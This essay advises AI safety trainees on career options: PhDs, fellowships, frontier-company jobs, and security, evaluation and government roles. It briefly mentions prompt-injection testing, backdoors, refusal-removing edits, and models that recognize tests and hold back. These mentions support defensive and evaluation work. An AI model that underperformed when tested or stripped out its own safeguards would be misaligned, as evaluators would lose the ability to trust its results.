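Suppose that AI able to make further human safety research pointless has the same chance of arriving in each year, with a median of ten years from now. The chance that it does not arrive during a five-year PhD is 2^(−5/10), or 71%. If the student does nothing useful before graduating, the degree must make each later year of research 1.4 times as valuable (1 ÷ 0.71) to match starting a research job now. With a median of three years, the chance falls to 31%, and each later year must be 3.2 times as valuable.

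Those figures understate the value of a PhD, because doctoral students do research. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* compares the degree to an entry-level research job. If a year of PhD research is worth half a year in the job, the required improvement falls to 1.2 times for the ten-year median and 2.1 times for the three-year median. It falls further for unplaced trainees, who don't have a research job to give up. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to choose a supervisor who will allow safety work from the first year, but a weaker reason to turn down a PhD when the alternative is another year of applications.

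There are strong reasons not to do a PhD only for the credential. Jad Tarifi, a former Google AI leader, argues in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste* (Fore, 2026) that AI will overtake students before they graduate. AI safety employers already care more about good work than about degrees. For engineers, *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* suggests that three or four years as a research engineer can be more relevant than a four-year doctorate, especially in areas that depend on large amounts of data and computing.

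### Into academia and out again

New AI PhDs have recently been more likely to stay in universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that their number in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024. It also found that the share going to industry stayed flat and that all of the growth went to academia. If "growth" means the number of graduates, those two findings conflict, because a flat share of a larger total means that industry also took more people. They are consistent if it means academia's share. Either way, the decade-long shift toward industry had stopped by 2024. The data cover all AI PhDs, so they don't measure how many graduates work on safety in either place.

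People with doctorates also enter AI safety training programs. Of the 26 participants in ARENA's June 2026 course, 12 held or were pursuing a doctorate, including eight who were doctoral students when they arrived. ARENA found that many of the 12 hoped to leave academia for AI safety. A trainee who skips the PhD will therefore compete for junior jobs with people who have one, and someone with a PhD in a subject other than machine learning may still need a bootcamp. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, so these figures don't show that a machine learning PhD fails to lead to safety work.

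Students can also leave before they finish. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic's alignment staff. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends treating the degree as a trial and setting a date in advance to decide whether to continue. A student can also leave temporarily for a fellowship, although one MATS alumnus reported that the absence had slightly strained relations with their supervisor.

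### One graduate over five years

The table shows each path to the end of 2031 for a computer science graduate who finishes a first fellowship at the end of November 2026 without an offer. The assumptions are that a second fellowship starts in June 2027 on MATS's winter terms and that a PhD pays $40,000 a year, a plausible American stipend.

| | Second fellowship | Independent research | Machine learning PhD |
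|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before it starts | About six months | Two to six weeks for a decision | About nine months |
| Pay | $17,000, plus $46,000 to $92,000 with an extension | About $63,000 from an average BlueDot career grant | About $170,000 by the end of 2031 |
| When the money ends | Between August 2027 and August 2028 | Probably within a year | Between 2030 and 2034 |
| Earliest likely safety job | Late 2027 | During 2027 | 2030, or sooner if the student leaves early |
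| Fallback | A grant, or a PhD from September 2028 | Industry, a fellowship or a PhD | Another job, with several years of research to show |

A second fellowship offers the best mix of pay and contact with employers, but the graduate can't count on a place, since MATS accepted only about 5% of applicants in summer 2026. Independent research starts soonest but is the least secure, since covering all five years would take at least five average grants in a row. The PhD pays less per month than either but is the only option likely to last until 2031.

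The graduate can delay the choice by applying for PhDs in December and for a grant to cover the months until September 2027. That would leave most of the year free for research and job applications. If a safety organization made an offer, the graduate could return the rest of the grant and give up the university place. The December deadline matters most, because a graduate who misses it can't start a PhD until September 2028, long after an average grant would have run out.

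## Capabilities and product jobs at AI companies

A job at an AI company pays a steady salary, which grants and fellowships do not, and safety training teaches some of the skills the job requires. But frontier AI companies are among the hardest employers to join, and at least one of them now hires a much smaller share of junior engineers than it did in early 2025. Trainees who get an offer must decide whether to accept work that helps make AI more powerful, and people in the field disagree sharply about whether they should.

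### From training to an offer

Much of what programs such as ARENA teach is work that engineers at frontier companies do every day, on a much larger scale. A fellow who has built a set of hard programming tasks to test whether a model is dangerous already knows much of how to build a set for training a model.

Fellowships teach less about working in a company's code. Employers told MATS Research that engineers need to navigate large production codebases, understand existing infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. A fellow who has spent three months writing experiments for one paper has had little practice at this. MATS Research relayed a suggestion that programs give fellows a large shared codebase to contribute to.

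Trainees may come across capabilities and product jobs while looking for safety roles. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for including AI company jobs such as prompt engineer, product research engineer and IT support on its job board. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that even a non-safety job at one of these companies can be the best next step for some readers.

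Trainees can also get into AI companies through their mentors. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind and is one of the best-known mentors in the field, had mentored 50 junior researchers by the time Robert Wiblin interviewed him in 2025. Seven of them (14%) worked at major AI companies, a count that includes those who joined safety teams.

80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised August 2024) mentions companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead. An unplaced trainee may find such a suggestion hard to refuse because they already hoped to join the company.

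Pay is high, especially for technical staff, and usually includes a financial stake in the company. It often rewards people for staying through the first few years. 80,000 Hours notes that government AI institutes can't match it. Even MATS's winter stipend would come to only about $77,000 over a full year. The gap depends heavily on what the company's shares turn out to be worth. It is mostly between employers, since safety researchers at a frontier company presumably also get company pay. The trainees with the most to gain financially are therefore those whose alternative is a nonprofit, a government job or another grant.

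### A fallback for experienced engineers

Most new graduates of safety programs can't realistically fall back on a capabilities role at a frontier company. None of the fellows in MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension had clearly reached the frontier company they had aimed for, and many had expected this difficulty. At least 60% of those who described their plans worried about their technical readiness, and one concern was that top companies asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

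A company that rejects someone from its safety team for lack of engineering experience is likely to reject them from its other technical teams for the same reason. A strong engineer whom the safety team turned down because it had nobody to supervise them has a better chance, and may suit a product team with more managers and openings.

AI coding tools have narrowed the junior route into these jobs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that between early 2025 and 2026, the junior share fell from 27% to 9% among the company's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% among all its technical staff. Advertised junior positions dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

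Anthropic tripled in size over the past year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, the number of junior technical staff roughly doubled even though their share fell by a third. Anthropic still hires beginners, but they now compete for about one in eleven technical openings, down from more than one in four.

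The same news report describes teams handing routine coding and debugging to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a related reason in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He says experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work, so "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

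Anthropic sells the tools it credits with these changes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing. The headcounts are harder to dispute than Anthropic's explanation for them. A newly famous company can attract more senior applicants and may hire fewer juniors for that reason alone. Most managers in the survey did not report cutting hiring because of AI.

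Interviews are changing too. Cawley (2026), in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, reports that the manager stopped because Claude does better in them than the candidates. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers, notes that many reports mistook this one team's practice for company policy. Still, Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgment more, relative to technical expertise. That should favor a trainee who has chosen and finished a research project over one whose main credential is a programming course.

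Product roles at other companies are a more practical fallback. 80,000 Hours recommends considering firms that build AI products, such as medical ones, without pushing toward more powerful general systems, because employees can learn machine learning there with less risk of doing harm. Beginners face a poor market there too. *A proposal* cites Stanford research finding that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. An engineer who left a software job for a fellowship can probably return to one, but a new graduate may find a product role as hard to get as a safety role.

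### Which jobs speed up frontier AI most

The jobs differ greatly in how directly they make frontier models more powerful. The table ranks them by directness, starting with the most direct.

| Type of role | What the work consists of | How it speeds up frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | Running larger training runs; improving data, model design and the efficient use of chips | Gives the next model a stronger starting point |
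| Post-training for reasoning, programming and research | Writing tasks and scoring rules, running reinforcement learning, measuring the results | Adds new abilities, which the company's own researchers can then use |
| Coding tools and agents | Building software that lets a model edit code, run programs and check its work | Speeds up researchers who use the tool, and brings in revenue |
| Other applications | Building customer-service tools, document search and similar products | Brings in revenue |
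| Sales, fundraising and operations | Finding customers and investors, recruiting, running the organization | Supplies money and staff for other teams |

Indirect effects on AI progress can be larger than direct ones. A fundraiser who secures money for a new data center may speed up AI more than an engineer who makes training slightly more efficient. In its original 2023 review, 80,000 Hours counted marketing, commercialization and fundraising among the roles somewhat likely to be harmful, because they tend to increase hype.

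In its 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours ranked post-training and applications well below scaling. It reasoned that the next generation of models would perform better mainly because of greater scale, better data and better algorithms, so refining the current generation would do little to speed up the arrival of the next. It acknowledged that better products attract investment, which pays for faster progress later.

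That reasoning is much weaker in 2026. In September 2024, a month after the revision, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Post-training has since given models new abilities in mathematics and programming, as well as making existing abilities usable.

Models have also started to do much of the work of building their successors. By August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the research organization. Engineers were also submitting 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025.

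Hours and code changes are poor measures of scientific progress, since an agent can work for hours on a bad idea. A comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not gives somewhat better evidence. The adopters added much more code after adopting them, and engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so someone may have started using them just as a large project began.

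The older claim therefore no longer holds for post-training that improves programming or research. An engineer who improves an agent this year may speed up work on next year's pretraining run. The claim still seems right for narrower tasks, such as adjusting a model's tone or adapting it to a bank's documents. Pretraining probably still ranks first, since every later stage builds on it, but by a smaller margin than in 2024.

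An engineer in a product job may affect the next model as much as someone on a research team if the company's own staff use the product. Anthropic, for example, sells its programming tool, Claude Code, to customers and also uses it internally.

80,000 Hours gives two reasons why speeding up AI might not increase the danger. If developers hold back now while computing power keeps growing, progress could later come in a more abrupt and dangerous burst. An unusually careful company that stays ahead might also keep less careful ones from setting the pace. Both arguments depend on guesses about the whole industry, so neither helps much with choosing between two jobs. 80,000 Hours still considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up the arrival of transformative AI.

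### Career capital

People who defend taking a capabilities or product job usually argue that it builds career capital, gives trainees influence inside the company, can lead to a transfer to a safety team, and does little harm because someone else would otherwise do the work. The strictest critics reject all four arguments and advise against any job at a frontier company, including on its safety team.

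Career capital is the strongest of the four arguments. Employees learn how companies build the most advanced models, meet people who will influence how AI develops and gain a credential that other employers recognize. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people these jobs are among the best preparation for safety work. It considers the benefit especially large early in a career, when the direct effect of the work is likely to be small.

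Critics answer that anyone who can get a research job at a frontier company can already do good research elsewhere, and that these companies are poor places to learn because teams are chaotic and mentors have little time. The first argument does not fit unplaced trainees, who may be able to do good research but have not found anyone to employ them to do it. The second has some support from Anthropic's research on its own engineers. Some reported fewer chances to mentor others because people now took their questions to Claude first, and one had noticed junior colleagues asking for help less often.

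The value of career capital also depends on how long someone has to use it. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives the example of spending a year to become 20% more productive, which takes about five years of better work to make up for (1 ÷ 0.2). If a trainee spent two years in a product job for the same 20% gain, making up for them would take ten. Todd thinks everyone should plan for at least five to ten years, so a short stay can be worthwhile, but in a long one the trainee needs to learn something they could not have learned in the first year.

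Some later employers may count the job against an applicant. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they have to assess.

### Influence from inside

Employees can sometimes change what a company does, and have more opportunity to do so at a large company than an outsider might expect. At Google DeepMind, Nanda found that managers were busy, machine learning staff tended to focus on present problems, and nobody had the job of looking for missed opportunities across the company. He had assumed that someone there would already be working on any safety measure worth adopting. Many useful measures met no opposition but would not have happened without the safety team. Decision makers found it much easier to accept a change when someone had already written the code.

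A few concerned employees could also matter a great deal at a company that otherwise pays little attention to safety. Todd argues that the first few precautions often require little money or effort and remove a large part of the risk, even if the company remains far from careful. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and obtained clarifications and commitments.

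Critics reply that new employees are too junior to change major decisions and don't have access to the most sensitive information. An employee may be able to expose wrongdoing only once, because the company can keep them away from important work afterward. Critics also note that many safety-minded people have left OpenAI. Todd agrees that most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years there.

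Nanda's account fits a safety job much better than a capabilities job. He credits most of his team's influence to researchers who produce evidence and working code for a few senior people, who then press for safer decisions. An engineer on a pretraining team has other deadlines and reports to a different manager. One reader of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that such an engineer could have more influence, because colleagues expect warnings from the safety team and may take them more seriously from one of their own. The engineer might also see developments that the safety team does not. The argument is plausible for a respected senior engineer, but the reader gave no examples.

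Nanda thinks certain people could do a lot of good at companies with little interest in safety. They would need to take initiative, think independently, work comfortably with people they disagree with and have experience getting things done in organizations. A new graduate may have the temperament but is unlikely to have the experience. 80,000 Hours treats influence on a company's culture as a possible bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join.

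### Moving to a safety team

A trainee might take a capabilities or product job in the hope of transferring to a safety role later. The best evidence that this can work is how frontier companies staff their safety teams. MATS Research found that these companies treat safety research and production work as separate roles. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers build the successful ones into the systems customers use. Companies fill the production roles largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know their systems and standards.

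An engineer in post-training or infrastructure therefore joins the group the company picks from for production safety work. The transfer could take a while, because these roles require senior engineering skills that usually take years to develop. A salesperson or recruiter gets no comparable advantage. Someone who wants to do safety research may not gain much either, since companies will consider outside fellows for research roles if they have the right expertise, such as in evaluating language models. Two more years of published research could help them more than two years of product work.

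The best-known careers do not show how often people transfer from capabilities or product jobs to safety teams. 80,000 Hours points to Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. Nanda joined a safety team as a researcher and took it over when its leader stepped down. None of the three moved from a capabilities or product job to a safety team at the same company.

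Transfers to safety teams surely happen at companies with thousands of employees, but without a count, a trainee can't tell whether one engineer in five transfers or one in a hundred. Before accepting an offer, they can ask the safety team how many of its members transferred from elsewhere in the company and how long they waited.

People can also move from safety work into development. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* warns that managers can tell safety staff to do development work they never signed up for or lose their jobs. 80,000 Hours advises employees to notice when their role changes and to act if it no longer does what they wanted.

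### Would someone else do the job anyway?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the job equally well. If an AI company has plenty of good applicants, one more person accepting an offer may make little difference to how fast it advances.

Suppose a trainee would produce 100 units of work a year, and the next candidate would produce 90. If the company has one opening and would fill it either way, the trainee adds only 10 units a year by accepting. A trainee who thinks the work is harmful would then be responsible for only a tenth of the harm it seems to do, but would still get the full salary and experience.

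The calculation fails if the company would hire both people, because the other candidate would contribute 90 units either way and the trainee would add the full 100. The trainee often won't know which case applies. If there is a 50% chance that the company would hire both, the trainee's expected addition is 55 units, the average of 10 and 100.

80,000 Hours thinks high salaries and fast hiring suggest that these companies are short of talent and are therefore more likely to hire both. Anthropic's growth fits that view, at least for experienced engineers. But MATS Research found that internal headcount limits kept some large organizations from growing, and a team with a fixed number of places is closer to the first case. The true figure may well be near 10 for a junior post that attracts hundreds of applicants, and could be close to 100 for a rare specialist.

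Even if a company has only one opening, the runner-up may take a job at a rival. If they displace someone who would have produced 80 units there, the rival also gains 10 units, bringing the industry's total gain to 20. This chain can continue until someone ends up working outside frontier AI.

Replaceability also looks different when many people face the same choice. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that considering only individual decisions misses what a community could do together. A company can replace one trainee who declines with the next person on its list, but if 50 good candidates decline, it must go 50 places further down, and their refusal may make others think twice about applying.

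A related defense is that one more person adds little to the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to capabilities research. But few of those authors were working on the largest models. If 300 people do the work that matters most, one more adds 1/300, which is 20 times as much. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't dismiss it completely.

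Some defenders of taking these jobs argue that a safety-minded employee is better than a replacement who doesn't care about the risks. The argument holds only if the employee does something useful with that concern, and the doubts about influence apply here too. 80,000 Hours also argues that there is a strong common-sense moral reason not to do harmful work, even if someone else would do it.

### How 80,000 Hours' advice has changed

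80,000 Hours has grown more cautious about these jobs since it first reviewed them. In 2023 it thought that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, but that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might even help. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to such work, and the 11 who replied disagreed.

Events over the following year changed its view, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, which announced the revision. Several senior safety staff had resigned from OpenAI, reportedly in part because the company had not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised. The revised review recommends avoiding most jobs at frontier companies, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about helping it. These jobs include research on more powerful models,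 as well as product, sales, communications and operations.

A trainee who uses only the job board may never see this advice. In a discussion of *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a reader proposed that 80,000 Hours flag high-risk company roles or list them separately. The reader also worried that the organization's encouragement had drawn ethically motivated people away from universities, where they could have been independent critics and government advisers. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president.

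In May 2026, Todd still said "it's complicated". He did not rule out helping a more safety-conscious company to win, but he warned that it is suspiciously convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company with high pay. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People who think alignment research has little hope tend to want an indefinite pause and see work at these companies as useless or harmful. People who expect AI to arrive regardless, and think humanity will probably cope, are much more willing to join.

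Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape Claude's character, after almost seven years at Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he judges the company to be good for the world in expectation, but does not treat that as decisive, because a particular job can do good inside an organization that does harm overall. That reasoning suits a role with its own safety purpose. It applies much less to someone in sales or pretraining, who mainly contributes to the company's success, so the case for taking such a job depends almost entirely on whether the company does more good than harm.

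Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. The worry matters less for unplaced trainees, since no other safety organization has hired them.

Todd and Nanda both advise people who want to improve safety from inside a company to join with a definite plan. An unplaced trainee could plan to spend two years working on evaluation infrastructure, next to a safety team that has hired engineers from the infrastructure group before, and set a date to leave if no transfer has come up. A trainee who has only a general hope of being useful later would do better to look first at companies that aren't building frontier models, where a mistaken choice would do less harm.

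## Moves into AI security, evaluation and government

Jobs protecting AI models from theft, testing them for dangerous abilities or advising governments about them are usually safety roles, so a trainee who hoped to do alignment research and takes one has changed specialty without leaving the field.

How long the move takes depends on the destination. For example, a recent graduate who specialized in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might finish a three-month fellowship at the end of November 2026 with one paper and no job offer. That graduate could plausibly start a job evaluating models by the summer of 2027. A security job would probably require another year or two of experience, and the next places on the main American government fellowships are likely to start in 2028.

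### Security

Frontier AI systems are high-value targets for attackers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Security Workstream*, the security program of an industry body for AI companies. Much of the security work is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards, so security staff limit which people and machines can read them and watch for signs of copying. Other staff secure the chips, the data centers and the software that isolates programs on a shared machine. Testers attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read.

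Interpretability trainees have a head start in attacking and defending the models themselves. *Applications open*, the announcement of a 2026 security bootcamp, lists backdoors, edits that remove a model's refusals, and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), all of which are familiar from alignment research. Trainees usually lack ordinary security knowledge, such as how networks and cryptography work, how an attacker gets from one machine to the next, and what to do during a break-in.

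The best-known evidence of demand for information security skills comes from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 13, 2023 to March 9, 2026. The board labels each posting with the one or few skills that matter most. Żurek found the information security label on 314 of 645 postings (48.7%) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic supplied 253 of these postings, but its own share was 45.5%, so it did not raise the overall share.

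The figure covers only postings that 80,000 Hours considers potentially high-impact, which would include a job guarding model weights but not a typical advertising job at Google, so it is not the share of all jobs at these companies. The count also pools three years, so it can't show whether demand is rising. For alignment trainees, the combinations of skills matter more than the overall figure. Of the 314 security postings, 129 also called for software engineering and only 52, about one in six, called for research, the skill that technical fellowships mainly teach.

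Few programs help people make the move. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* announced a four-week course in London in August 2025 for AI safety researchers and engineers who were new to security. The course was close to ideal for the interpretability trainee. It covered all expenses, and participants spent most of each day programming in pairs. In the last week they worked with a mentor on a project such as reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled setting.

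The second edition, held in Singapore in April 2026, was instead for experienced security professionals. It lasted seven days, had 10 to 12 places, and asked for at least five years of hands-on security experience but no background in AI. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a four-month remote program, is also for experienced security professionals. It makes sense for organizers to teach AI to security experts instead of the reverse, because machine learning basics fit into a few weeks of preparatory reading, while security experience takes years to gain. But this leaves alignment trainees with fewer options. One remaining option is *Machine Learning Security Research Fellow*, a one-year research fellowship at the security firm Trail of Bits that suits doctoral students and recent graduates.

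Evidence on placements is missing. When the organizers announced the Singapore bootcamp, months after the London course ended, they did not mention where the London participants had gone.

### What AI hackers do to junior security jobs

AI models became much better at finding security flaws in 2026, and hiring rose at the same time. Tech Newsday's *AI boom is driving a surge in cybersecurity jobs* cites Glassdoor data showing 11% more listings for cybersecurity advisors than a year earlier. It links the rise partly to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and describes one set of flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly 27 years.

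Gizmodo's *There's at Least One Job That AI Isn't Killing* offers two explanations for the hiring. Companies may fear attackers who use AI, or they may need people to repair insecure code that their own staff wrote with AI tools. The article presents the second as likelier, citing research that found security problems in more than 5,000 apps built this way. Under either explanation, companies need more security staff for now. But neither is much evidence of how many beginners they will hire, and people rarely start their careers as advisors.

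AI's effect on junior security staff probably depends on the task. Scanning software for known kinds of flaw is a common way to start in security, and it's also what AI does best. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) already includes £70 million for a center that will use AI tools to do this kind of work, finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Finding more security flaws also creates more repair work. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, decide which ones to fix first and install the fixes without breaking anything. The US agency responsible for civilian cyber defense now requires other agencies to deal with the highest-risk flaws within three days. A junior employee could help with this work, but the judgment it requires comes mostly from knowing the systems well.

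The most likely result is more demand for security staff overall and a harder start for beginners, but this is a guess. In 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* called for a good forecast of how models like Mythos would change the need for security skills, and treated the value of new training programs as depending on the answer.

The interpretability trainee would therefore do well to spend a year or two in a general security or infrastructure job before applying to protect model weights. This would also move them into an experience range with more openings. In 80,000 Hours' March 2025 breakdown of AI-related jobs, roles for people with one to four or five to nine years of experience were the most common and had grown the most. The breakdown covers AI jobs of all kinds, so the pattern in security could differ.

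### Evaluation

Evaluators do similar work at AI companies, at independent organizations such as METR, and at government institutes. They design tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as helping to plan a cyberattack. They give the model the tools it would need, run it many times on each task and score the results. They must also check that a low score means the model can't do the task, since a model may recognize a test and hold back. They then explain to decision-makers how much they can conclude from the result.

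Of the three moves, this is the smallest for ARENA and MATS graduates because the skills are nearly the same. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, advertised for its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. In the advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute asked scientists for hands-on research with language models and experience with a machine learning library or an evaluation framework. Training through MATS or a similar program counted in an applicant's favor. Possible projects included using probes to detect bad intentions that a model's behavior doesn't reveal.

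The interpretability trainee nearly meets the scientist requirements by the end of the fellowship. The engineer role is harder to qualify for because it requires writing production-quality code and experience running language models at scale. Both roles require directing AI agents and checking their work. Scientists also have to find flaws in companies' safety claims, which a fellow who has only defended their own paper may never have practiced.

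A month or two of preparation could fill much of the gap. The trainee could take a published evaluation, test whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, and post the code and results. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that leaders of AI safety organizations strongly recommended publishing work because it lets employers see what an applicant can do. The same project would support an application to a frontier company's safety team.

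The main obstacle is the small number of openings. The institute accounted for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings on the job board analysed in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, or about 70 a year. Of the institute's postings, 117 called for research skills, or about 39 a year. Even if each posting led to several hires, there would be far too few jobs for one year's technical fellows.

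Hiring also happens in rounds. The transparency posts closed on June 7, 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* had a deadline of September 6. In late November the institute's *Careers* page showed no open research posts, possibly because it was between rounds. In October the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, whose budget had been £66 million a year. If the new money is spread over three years, it would increase the annual budget by about 60%. Some will go on computing, and any jobs it pays for may not appear until well into 2027.

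These jobs are also slightly more senior than they look. The transparency team welcomed applicants with a range of experience, but expected to hire at a level paying £85,000 to £95,000, one step above the institute's lowest technical band of £65,000 to £75,000. Selection could involve six stages, including a technical assessment and three interviews. If a suitable post opens in January, the trainee could realistically start by the summer, but would need other income until then.

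### Government work and who may do it

Government jobs range from testing models to drafting laws, and technical trainees are usually much better prepared to test models. MATS Research found that many technically strong candidates for policy jobs didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They also had to learn to write short memos for non-experts, work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins. Employers thought people learned this mainly by working in government, and they valued a government placement far more than an independent policy project.

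The leaders in Barnes's survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. They counted legal work, contributions to public consultations and even wide reading as experience, so trainees can start gaining it before anyone hires them.

Citizenship is harder to change, but the UK is unusually open to foreign applicants for technical jobs. Its AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for the institute's other jobs must meet civil service rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or permanent residence.

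Security vetting further limits who can get these jobs. The transparency team strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. A foreign trainee who has spent only a few months at a London fellowship may get the visa but still be at a disadvantage. The highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten years of residence. The AI Security Institute requires it for the post on chemical and biological risks advertised as *Research Scientist*. Much lower-paid jobs can also require it, such as a two-year post at The Alan Turing Institute that offered £45,505 to £51,465 in June 2026.

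The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has voluntary agreements with AI companies and tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Its future is uncertain. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that a 2026 executive order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role in a new classified test of models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, will decide which models the new rules cover.

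Some of CAISI's work is unclassified, while the NSA generally requires a full clearance, which can take a year or more to get and often involves a polygraph test. If more evaluation work moves to the NSA, American trainees will wait longer to do it and most foreign trainees won't be able to do it at all. OpenAI and others have pushed for CAISI to keep its role, and Horizon considers it an open question whether the work will move.

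In the European Union, the main destination is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. Its staff normally need EU citizenship and have to live in or near Brussels. The 80,000 Hours job board listed only a few public-sector jobs in the EU in three years. But the organizations in Barnes's survey had trouble hiring European citizens who understood AI, so an EU citizen with technical training may have less competition than an American.

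### Placement fellowships

Most American routes into policy for newcomers are fellowships that pay people to work in a government office or think tank. The two main ones are Horizon, which focuses on AI and biotechnology, and TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives Horizon's terms for 2027. Horizon has also added a faster program for people who already have relevant experience. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) describes it. TechCongress gives its terms in *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and, for people in mid-career, in *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

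| Program | Usual experience | Annual rate of pay | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years of work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months from summer 2027 |
| Horizon fellow | 3 or more years of work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months from summer 2027, renewable |
| Horizon Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 or more years of work | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | As soon as possible after a July 2026 deadline |
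| TechCongress fellow | 2 to 6 years of work, or a new graduate degree | $78,000 | January to October 2027 |
| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 or more years of work | $96,750 | January to December 2027 |

The 2027 Horizon fellowship also includes $17,000 toward benefits. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, so recent graduates can't use the fellowship to enter a federal agency directly.

TechCongress accepts US citizens and people eligible for DACA, a program for immigrants who arrived as children. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, fellows don't need a security clearance, although committees that handle secret material may be reluctant to host people without one. Horizon's Rapid Response program requires US citizenship and prefers a clearance. Under earlier terms that Opportunity Desk published, Horizon's main fellowship was also open to permanent residents,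 but it did not sponsor visas, and non-citizens might be ineligible for placements that required a clearance.

Both programs are small, with about 50 places between them for 2026. Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* gives its 2026 intake as 35, on top of more than 80 fellows placed since 2022. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan counts 15 TechCongress fellows placed in January 2026 and nearly 140 since 2015. TechCongress had hoped to recruit 20 in 2026. AI safety trainees had to compete for places in both programs with lawyers, doctors and climate experts.

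Nearly every fellow finds a host, but this is weak evidence of demand because the programs, not the host offices, pay the fellows. Their later careers are more informative. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government jobs. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third join think tanks or civil society groups, and a third go to industry, usually in jobs that involve more policy work than the ones they had before. If Horizon counts policy jobs at companies as policy, the two programs' outcomes could be nearly the same.

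A stricter measure is how many fellows Congress itself hires. By mid-2025, 30 of 123 TechCongress fellows (24%) had become full-time congressional staff. None of these figures measures how many alumni work on severe risks from AI, since a former fellow who drafts broadband rules would also count as a success.

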